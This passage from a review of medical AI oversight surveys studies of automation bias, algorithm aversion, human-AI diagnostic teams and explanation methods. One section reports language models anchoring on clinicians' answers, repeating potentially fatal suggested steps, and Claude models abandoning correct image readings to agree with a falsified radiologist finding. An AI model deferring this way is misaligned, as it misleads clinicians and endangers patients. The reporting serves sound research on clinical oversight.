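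### What experiments with human-AI teams found

The formula shows when a review would help but not what reviewers typically achieve. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, as clinicians who check AI usually do.

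Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

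One set of experiments in the collection compared different tasks using the same screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy. On classifying pictures of birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81%, and the two together 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored only 55%, and the two together 69%.

By the formula, participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to raise accuracy from 73% to 90% on the birds. On the hotel reviews, where accuracy fell from 73% to 69%, they must have overridden at least 5% of its right answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That would weaken oversight of superior AI, because the clinicians who most need to judge when to defer would be the worst at it.

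The results varied greatly between experiments, though, and many of the participants were students or online workers. The comparison is also demanding, because it uses whichever of the human or the AI turned out to score higher, while a hospital has to choose between them before it knows which will do better on its own patients. Picking the higher of two noisy scores also slightly overstates the winner's performance.

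More recent work has found much the same. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and read experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outliers). Only 54 of about 450 experiments allowed that comparison, so most did not measure whether the AI would have done better by itself.

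That omission probably explains why studies of AI in medicine tend to sound more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for human-AI teams, but a study can show such a benefit simply by giving clinicians an AI that is better than they are. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), for example, counts how many wrong diagnoses physicians corrected after seeing the AI's suggestion and how many right ones they abandoned. This is the break-even arithmetic with the roles exchanged, so it shows whether the AI improves the physician's diagnosis. A hospital deciding whether to require review needs to know whether the physician improves the AI's diagnosis.

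*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 52 studies of clinical work. AI could improve clinicians' performance, but the two together rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they first made up their own minds. A likely reason is that clinicians who have committed to an answer are more reluctant to change it, which lowers accuracy if the AI is usually right.

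There is less evidence about language models. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025, and only two could be combined to compare clinicians' diagnostic accuracy with and without the model. The combined result was compatible with anything from a large loss of accuracy to an enormous gain. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using the AI did not always do better than the AI by itself.

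*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomized trial in which physicians gained little or nothing from access to a language model that outscored them when it worked alone. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to the model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access may have overruled good advice, asked the model poor questions, or not asked it anything, but the scores don't show which.

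### Pooling answers without overrides

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) got a much better result from combining people and AI in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors submit and solve cases, along with more than 40,000 diagnoses by physicians. They also asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

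Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the five models combined outperformed 85% of physicians. Adding a single physician's answers improved accuracy, even for the five models combined. Groups of several physicians and several models did best.

This worked because the physicians' and models' errors only partly overlapped. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, compared with 51% of cases overall, so physicians found the models' misses harder than average. That rate of about a third is roughly a ceiling on h, and a fairly generous one, because it counts a diagnosis anywhere on the physician's list.

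The physicians answered without seeing the models' lists, so they weren't overriding them. A formula combined the answers afterwards. It weighted each source by its past accuracy, then gave a diagnosis full credit for first place on a list, half for second, a third for third place, and so on.

Suppose a model has a weight of 0.6 and a physician has a weight of 0.4. The model lists lupus first and lymphoma second, and the physician lists only lymphoma. Lupus scores 0.6. Lymphoma scores 0.7, with 0.3 from the model and 0.4 from the physician, and moves into first place. If the physician had instead named a disease that the model did not list, it would have scored 0.4 and lupus would have stayed first. The physician can therefore move a diagnosis the model already listed into first place, but she can't replace the model's answer with one that only she listed. A rule like this keeps f low while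 using much of what she knows.

The same physicians might have done worse if they had seen the models' answers and then made the final decision themselves. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also reports that combining independent human and AI judgements is more accurate than giving people AI advice. Liu and colleagues compared two arrangements in which the clinician makes the final decision, so their results don't contradict this.

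However, the models date from 2024 or earlier and left the correct diagnosis off their lists in at least a third of cases. Current models make fewer errors, and physicians may know the correct diagnosis in fewer of the cases these models still get wrong. Analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* also notes that the study did not involve real patients. In a clinic, a physician would have to diagnose every case independently, which takes longer than glancing at the AI's output.

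### Would AI do better without the clinician?

In JAMA in August 2026, Emanuel and colleagues used the experiments with overrides to argue that human correction is likely to worsen a superior AI. They say AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing tests, and that the gap will widen because AI is improving while physicians lose skill by relying on it. They add that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also beats the two together. They conclude that in the near future AI alone may give better care at those tasks than physicians with AI, which they call "unsettling" but probable, according to epocrates.

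Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in that conclusion. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health and that Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai Health, OpenAI and other AI ventures. This is a reason to check their evidence, though much of it comes from researchers with no connection to either company.

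The American Medical Association objects to the first step. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that some of the essay's studies were only simulations and that some contradicted its conclusion, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). His example was a February 2026 study in which most people could not get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that physicians still match or beat AI in a few studies, such as one on an intermittent irregular heartbeat.

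Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, accepts more of the argument. A physician himself, he predicts in his book *A Giant Leap* that the best care will come from physicians with AI. He agrees that AI will often outperform doctors if someone gives it a "curated set of facts", and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he argues that patients usually don't know which facts matter, so a physician has to draw them out. He cites an Oxford study, apparently the one Whyte mentioned, in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received the written case.

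Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople in that study were describing somebody else's symptoms. One of them turned "the worst headache of their life" into a bad headache, which a real patient would be unlikely to do. They also cite a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients online and recommended treatment. The physicians had access to its recommendations and still made worse ones. Real visits are better evidence than a simulation, but the physicians may not have read the AI's advice, so some of the gap may come from ignoring it rather than from mistakenly overriding it. Wachter also expects AI to learn to make sense of messy real cases eventually, but he disagrees about what follows from that. He thinks the essay undervalues what physicians offer beyond diagnosing and choosing treatments, and that patients will probably still want it.

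The third step is best supported as a claim about averages. Vaccaro and colleagues found the loss it predicts, and Liu and colleagues found little complementarity in clinics. Emanuel and colleagues attribute these results partly to algorithm aversion, the habit of giving a machine's output less weight than its record deserves, which they say is strongest among highly trained experts. But the step doesn't hold in every case, since physicians improved the results of models that outperformed them in a study by Zöller and colleagues, which used a formula to limit the physicians' influence.

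Emanuel and colleagues use chess as a parallel. By their account, an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had overtaken the best human-computer teams. So for some years, computers seem to have played better than people but still benefited from human help. Diagnosis could go through a similar period, which could last longer for some diseases than for others.

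An AI's accuracy may also be inconsistent across cases. It can be right in 95% of all cases but in only 60% of those with, say, an unusual anatomy. A reviewer then needs an h/f above 19 to improve results overall, but only above 1.5 to improve them in the weaker group. Removing her from every case would give up any improvement in that group, while sending her only those cases could keep it, if someone can identify them in advance.

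An AI with human review can do worse than the AI alone and still be better than what patients get now. In the experiments where the AI outperformed people, people with AI still did much better than people without it (g = 0.74). A hospital that isn't allowed to use an AI unsupervised can therefore still benefit from using it with review.

Other replies concern what physicians do besides diagnosing. Whyte asked Owens whether "simply performing a diagnostic test" is the practice of medicine, and said he didn't think so. Wachter compares the physician to a hotel doorman, who does more than open the door, and whose value a hotel may discover only after replacing him with an automatic one. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that physicians' mistakes kill people, whereas keeping a doorman doesn't. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, argue that clinicians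 must remain accountable for treatment however accurate AI becomes (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026).

These replies support keeping a physician with the patient, but they don't show that she should be free to overrule the diagnosis. A hospital could ask her to take the history, explain the result and decide on treatment with the patient, and still require another test before she rejects the AI's reading of a scan.

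## Do clinicians catch the AI's errors in practice?

Clinicians can fall short of the break-even condition in two opposite ways. One is automation bias, where they accept the AI's output even though their own judgement or the evidence should have led them to reject it, and so leave its errors uncorrected. The other is algorithm aversion, where they give the output too little weight and override correct answers.

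The endocrinologist assessing the thyroid nodule would show automation bias if she could see it was an ordinary cyst but ordered a biopsy because the software flagged it. She would show algorithm aversion if she dismissed the flag even though the software had a much better record than hers on such nodules. A 2024 joint statement from five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, describes both tendencies.

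Automation bias can make a clinician miss something because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission), or replace a correct judgement with the machine's wrong answer (an error of commission). Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) take these terms from earlier automation research in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*. Researchers first described the bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

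### Following wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports the best-known radiology experiment on this question. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system look trustworthy. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

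Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they think is AI advice, not how they work with a real product. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the results don't show how well the same radiologists would have graded those 12 on their own, and some of the 12 may have been difficult.

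In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme using real commercial AI software. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and then read them again with the AI six weeks later. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median reader found 71% of those cancers unaided and 39% with the AI.

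These readers could therefore see most of the cancers that the AI missed. If they had stuck to their own readings, they would have corrected about 71% of the AI's misses, but they corrected 39%. One reason may be that they searched less thoroughly when they had the AI. On those cancers, eye-tracking cameras showed that the readers' eyes came to rest slightly less often with the AI than without it, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. The difference is small, but it fits a less thorough search better than it fits readers noticing the cancer and then deciding to dismiss it.

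False alarms did not mislead readers in the same way. The AI had wrongly marked the mammograms of 14 healthy women, and readers correctly cleared 21% of these without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it without the AI, but only two did so when the AI displayed three false prompts. The prompts had suspicion scores of 35% or lower, which may have reassured the readers. Everyone also read without the AI first, and they may have been more willing to clear a mammogram on a second reading.

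A missing prompt did more harm than a false one in this study, so the researchers advise software makers to minimize missed cancers. Having the software mark more areas could help, but it takes up readers' time. Readers spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none.

In another experiment, false alarms did mislead inexperienced readers, but not very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers look for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

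Experience may have protected these readers better than the readers in Dratsch's study because the AI marked a particular spot. An expert who looks at the marked artery can recognize a harmless widening where a branch begins. A BI-RADS grade covers the whole mammogram, so it doesn't give the reader such a specific finding to check.

But skill doesn't always protect readers from the software's errors. Roy and colleagues cite an older study of computer-aided detection. Software prompts raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. The software was worse than the best readers, so they had the most to lose by following it.

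How often people follow bad advice also varies between studies. In a Milan experiment reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases.

A clinician who changes her answer after seeing the AI's may be correcting an oversight rather than showing automation bias. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they had revised their readings. When they changed the grade, some said the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they kept the grade and only became more or less confident in it, the main reason was trust in the AI. The final report would not show whether a resident had checked the image again or only felt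 surer because the AI agreed with her.

### Giving good advice too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite tendency in a much larger group. In the study, 227 radiologists estimated the probability that patients' chest X-rays showed particular abnormalities, sometimes with the AI's estimate and sometimes without it. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy here means agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

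Radiologists who saw the AI's estimates moved their own about 18% closer to them, but on average became no more accurate. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI did not have, improved their accuracy slightly. So the radiologists' readings and the AI's each had something to add to the other, but the radiologists combined them badly.

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weight that radiologists gave to each source:

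log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times as likely its output is if the patient has an abnormality as if the patient does not. If this evidence were independent of the radiologist's, both weights should be 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's output is nine times as likely in patients who have one as in patients who don't. With both weights at 1, she would multiply her odds by nine, giving 9 to 4, or 69%. With the weights in the formula, she reaches only about 34%.

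The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both estimates came largely from the same X-ray. Underweighting the AI would not by itself explain why they gained nothing, since an estimate that moves too little in the right direction still improves.

For example, suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts one patient's risk at 40%, while the AI puts it at 30%. On its own, the AI's estimate is a reason to worry, because it is three times the usual risk. But if it reflects the same shadow, the radiologist has already counted that evidence and should probably lower her estimate toward the AI's. The formula instead raises it to about 50%.

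The radiologists in the experiment tended to raise their estimates when the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, although combining both sources correctly would have lowered them. The AI therefore made them less accurate when it was uncertain and more accurate when it was confident that a condition was absent, and the effects roughly cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most patients would be better served by the AI alone or a radiologist alone than by a radiologist with AI.

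These findings are compatible with Dratsch's. His radiologists saw a definite grade from a system that had been right ten times out of ten, while Agarwal's saw a probability, which is easier to discount. The weight of 0.26 is also for a typical radiologist. Weights varied from person to person, and 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI.

### Both mistakes in one trial

A trial of PulmoFoundation, an AI that reads microscope slides of lung tissue, recorded both mistakes among the same eight pathologists. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each pathologist diagnosed 658 cases twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the AI's prediction on the screen and once without it. Half of them started with the AI. The questions included whether a tumour had begun in the lung or spread there,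 and whether tissue that a surgeon had just removed was cancerous.

The pathologists were right in 83.2% of cases without the AI and 91.7% with it. They also worked faster with it, and the junior ones gained most. But the AI alone was right 97.7% of the time, so the pathologists' review lowered accuracy by six percentage points from the AI's level.

The paper's tables let us work out where those points went. Eight pathologists each read the same 658 cases with and without the AI, which gives 5,264 pairs of readings.

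| Pathologist's diagnosis | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI, right with it | 4,327 | 22 |
| Right without AI, wrong with it | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong without AI, right with it | 473 | 4 |
| Wrong without AI, wrong with it | 324 | 82 |
| Total | 5,144 | 120 |

When the AI was wrong, the pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of 120 readings, so h was about 22%. When it was right, they gave a wrong diagnosis in 344 of 5,144, so f was about 7%. They were therefore only about three times as likely to depart from a wrong prediction as from a right one. With an AI this accurate, the break-even condition required them to be 43 times as likely, which would have meant giving a wrong diagnosis in only 26 of the readings the AI got right.

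In 93 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its prediction. The pathologist had been right unaided and then adopted the AI's mistake in only 12 of those 93, so automation bias was less severe than the total suggests. In the other 81, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. The AI may still have done some harm in those cases by confirming a wrong idea, since pathologists were more confident on average when they used it, and in a real laboratory a less confident pathologist might ask a colleague.

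Most of the AI's errors were on cases that the pathologists also found hard. Without the AI, they were right in 83% of all readings but in only 34 (28%) of these 120. Even if they had kept all 34 correct diagnoses, h would have been only a little higher.

Algorithm aversion accounted for many more errors. In 797 readings, the AI was right and the pathologist had been wrong without it. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, the pathologist switched to the right answer in 473 of these and stayed wrong in the other 324, or about four in ten.

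The exact rates might be different in practice. All eight pathologists saw the same cases, so the 120 wrong predictions come from only 15 patients' slides. The pathologists all worked at one hospital, which had also supplied much of the data for developing the AI. At two outside hospitals, the AI was clearly worse at telling primary lung tumours from metastases in surgical specimens, and a less accurate AI would leave pathologists more errors to catch. The pathologists in the study also had only digital slides, but in practice a pathologist who doubts a prediction can often order another stain.

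The pathologists also had little to help them judge when to doubt the AI. The screen showed its predicted diagnosis but not its confidence, and all 15 of its errors were among the 242 cases where its confidence was lowest. The AI was right on the other 416 cases, so every disagreement there was the pathologist's mistake. But even on the 242, the pathologists scored 87% with the AI, while the AI alone scored 94%.

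### Agreement in a working hospital

Researchers can calculate h and f in an experiment because they know the right answers, but a hospital usually knows only whether its clinicians agreed with the AI.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists in a large health system that introduced AI at its eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The scans look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, which kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of those treated. When the software flags a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue with a bright orange alert and a heat map over the suspicious area. Unflagged scans keep their place in the queue and get a grey marker.

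The radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Most patients scanned for a clot do not have one, so a radiologist who never looked at the AI's results would also agree with most of the negatives. The 97% therefore doesn't show whether the radiologists trusted the AI more when it found nothing or how carefully they looked at those scans, and Taib's mammogram readers became less accurate where the software had marked nothing.

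The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two explanations. The radiologists may have learned, by finding out which flagged patients really had clots, that the AI was right more often than they had thought. Or they may have developed automation bias and begun to accept its flags with too little scrutiny.

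The two explanations have opposite implications for patients, and deciding between them requires knowing how many flags were false. If 12 of every 100 flags were false, the radiologists must have dismissed at least 18 real clots per 100 flags in the first year and later learned to accept them. If 30 of every 100 were false, the radiologists could have rejected exactly the right ones at first, but by the second year they would have been accepting at least 18 false alarms per 100 flags. Those patients would probably receive blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding, for a clot they did not have.

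A later scan could show whether the AI or the radiologist was right the first time, but of the 35,896 patients who had a first scan with the AI, only 1,375 (3.8%) had another within 30 days. These patients are unlikely to be typical, since doctors presumably order a second scan mostly for patients who are still unwell or get worse. The group would also leave out any patient who recovered without treatment, went to a different hospital or died at home after the radiologist wrongly rejected the AI's flag.

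The second scan can also be misleading about the first. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect, radiologist and AI agreed on 54% of the follow-up scans that there was no clot. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or she may have been right and the clot dissolved after treatment. A new clot can also form within a month, making a mistaken first diagnosis look correct.

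Death rates at 30 days, 90 days and one year hardly changed after radiologists began using the AI, even though each was reading nearly twice as many of these scans a month. This is some evidence against disastrous harm. But death rates are a poor measure of whether radiologists judged the AI's flags correctly, because patients who need such a scan die of many things, and only a small share of them had a diagnosis that depended on whether the radiologist accepted the AI's answer. A better test would be for several independent specialists to reread the scans behind a random sample of accepted and rejected flags, without knowing what the AI or the first radiologist had decided.

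Individual radiologists also differed widely, even after years of use. Some rejected half of the positive flags and others almost none. The software recorded how often they moved the cursor over an alert to inspect it. Radiologists who inspected about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of positive flags. Those who inspected few (8%) and those who inspected many (45%) both agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the low-inspection group was bypassing the AI, while the high-inspection group was examining its findings closely. A hospital that looked only at rejection rates could not tell these two groups apart.

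### Should the clinician or the AI go first?

If clinicians defer too much to some answers and too little to others, the order in which they see information might matter. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this with a language model in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They built on a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which fifty physicians gained almost nothing from a model that outscored them, perhaps because the physicians did not know how to question it effectively.

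Everett and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a clinician. The clinician and the AI each analyse the case. The AI then sets out where they agree and disagree, lists the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and invites the clinician to discuss it.

Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Those who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score with the AI. The AI's analysis clearly helped the physicians, but there was no sign that they did better with it than the AI did alone.

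The trial was too small to settle which order is better, because it could reliably detect only a difference of ten percentage points or more, and the overall difference was three. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher than those who saw it second. Those who saw it second improved on these decisions in 52 cases and got worse in 12.

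Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, and they credit their better result to the way their system organizes the work. That is plausible, because the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. But some of the gain may come from the physicians having more experience with generative AI, since 32% had never used it in the earlier trial, compared with 8% in the later one.

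The trial also revealed a problem with asking the AI for a second opinion. Physicians who went first pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently but often didn't. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in only 3% when it had not. The AI had anchored on the physician's view, meaning that it started from her answer and did not move far enough away. She might take the overlap as confirmation, even though part of it came from her own answer.

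Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect in 21 versions of eight language models, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model diagnosed a case alone, then again after seeing a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. When an expert's list included the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their own answers 20 percentage points more often, on average, than they had alone. Some of that improvement must come from copying the expert's list.

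The researchers also wrote lists of diagnoses that an inexperienced clinician might produce, leaving out the correct one. After seeing these lists, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o's rate fell by almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall at its high reasoning setting. GPT-5's rate fell by about ten points with reasoning switched off and by between two and four points at its higher reasoning settings.

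The misleading lists also proposed next steps that could hurt the patient, and physicians had graded these steps by severity. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps graded as potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 11%. Everett's figure of 48% comes from a version of GPT-4, so it may overstate the problem for a hospital that uses a more resistant model. The hospital would need to test its own model to find out, because a clinician cannot tell from the answer which parts the AI would have reached without her input.

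The AI's reasoning may not reveal it either. In a pilot study with only 20 cases, Roy and colleagues asked several Claude models a question about a medical image and, after they answered, gave them a false finding. The strongest model abandoned 10 of its 13 correct answers when the finding was a sentence attributed to a radiologist, but only one when the same finding came from a software tool it could consult. The format also differed, so the radiologist's authority may not fully explain the gap.

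In one case, the model first described a normally domed diaphragm. After the false report, it described lungs so overexpanded that the dome had disappeared, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". Anyone who read only the second answer would think this finding came from the image.

Disagreement with the AI is often a clinician's only warning of an error, and she loses that warning if the AI copies her mistake. A hospital can prevent this by running the AI before it receives the clinician's opinion and hiding the result until she has recorded that opinion. The clinician and the AI then read the case separately, as in the study where Zöller and colleagues pooled physicians' and models' diagnoses. However, the studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed suggest that clinicians gain less from the AI when they have to answer first.

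## Do explanations let clinicians check what they cannot see?

A clinician who disagrees with an AI often sees only its answer, which gives her little help in judging which of them is wrong. An explanation could give her more to check. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the FDA has asked developers to make their software's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis.

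For oversight, an explanation has to help her tell wrong answers from right ones, not just make her trust the AI more.

### What each kind of explanation shows

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. One method is to cover each small patch of the image in turn and record how far the AI's score falls. Suppose an AI gives a thyroid nodule a cancer score of 0.90. If covering the nodule's left edge lowers the score to 0.40, and covering any other patch barely changes it, the map shows the left edge in red. Grad-CAM, another common method, produces a similar map by calculating which of the network's internal features most affect the score and where they occur in the image.

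The endocrinologist can then look at the left edge again. A jagged border would support the flag, while a measurement mark left by the sonographer would be a reason to doubt it. But if the edge has both, the map doesn't show which one raised the score.

A list of influential features serves the same purpose for numbers and records. Many lists use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. Suppose a model puts the average patient's risk of pneumonia at 10%. Fever alone raises it to 30%, low oxygen alone raises it to 20%, and the two together raise it to 60%. Fever adds 20 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. Low oxygen adds 10 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so its value is 20. The two values add up to the 50-point rise from 10% to 60%.

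A clinician can check whether the patient really has a fever and whether the oxygen reading came from a loose sensor. The list doesn't show whether fever should carry so much weight in the model, or that 20 of the 50 points arise only when both signs are present.

Software can also retrieve past cases with a known diagnosis, so the clinician can judge whether her patient's scan resembles them. But she cannot tell whether the AI responded to the resemblance she sees. A related method alters the patient's own image just enough to change the AI's answer, for example by smoothing the nodule's border.

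A language model can write out its reasoning, and a clinician can check many of the claims in it, such as that the patient has lupus or that a certain drug causes a rash. But the text alone doesn't show whether those facts led to the model's diagnosis.

### When the marked region looks normal

These explanations are most useful when they lead the clinician to something she can recognise. If a heat map marks a jagged border, she can confirm it by eye, even if she would never have noticed it unaided.

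Suppose instead that REDMOD flagged a scan because of its texture, and a heat map marked a part of the pancreas that looks normal. The map would not help the radiologist, who would see normal tissue there whether the AI was right or wrong. A list of texture scores would be no better, because she cannot judge by eye whether a score is suspicious. Earlier scans from patients who later developed cancer might not help either, since they could also look normal.

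A heat map could still expose some errors. If it marked the spine instead of the pancreas, the radiologist would have a reason to doubt the flag even if she could not read the texture herself. But a heat map only helps in this way if clinicians notice such clues and act on them.

### Explanations of a biased AI

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations let clinicians check a diagnostic AI. 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read case descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

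The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, and Malcom and Smith report that the biased models' maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. A clinician who understood such a map could have worked out that the AI was responding to the patient's age. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the clinicians' unaided 73.0%.

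| AI model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost with the biased models, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial doesn't rule out a useful effect, but even a gain at the top of that range would have recovered only about two-thirds of the 11 points.

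The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that verifying an AI's output is more reliable than explaining it, and cites the 9.1-point drop in accuracy as evidence. But accuracy fell at least as much without the heat maps, so the trial shows that explanations failed to prevent the harm, not that they caused it.

Later experiments have mostly found that explanations help people accept good advice more than reject bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed correct AI advice 70% of the time without a written explanation and 75% with one. They overrode incorrect advice 40% of the time without one and 38% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were about 1.5 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice with explanations, and 1.3 times as likely without. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, the break-even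 condition requires them to be four times as likely.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they made things worse, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

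In one of the two negative studies, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. In the other, more detailed explanations lowered the accuracy of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer. Both positive studies used designs meant to counter automation bias, such as showing contrasting explanations rather than a single one supporting the AI's answer. Half of the physicians in Wagner and Schlippe's survey also trusted false diagnoses, regardless of the kind of explanation given.

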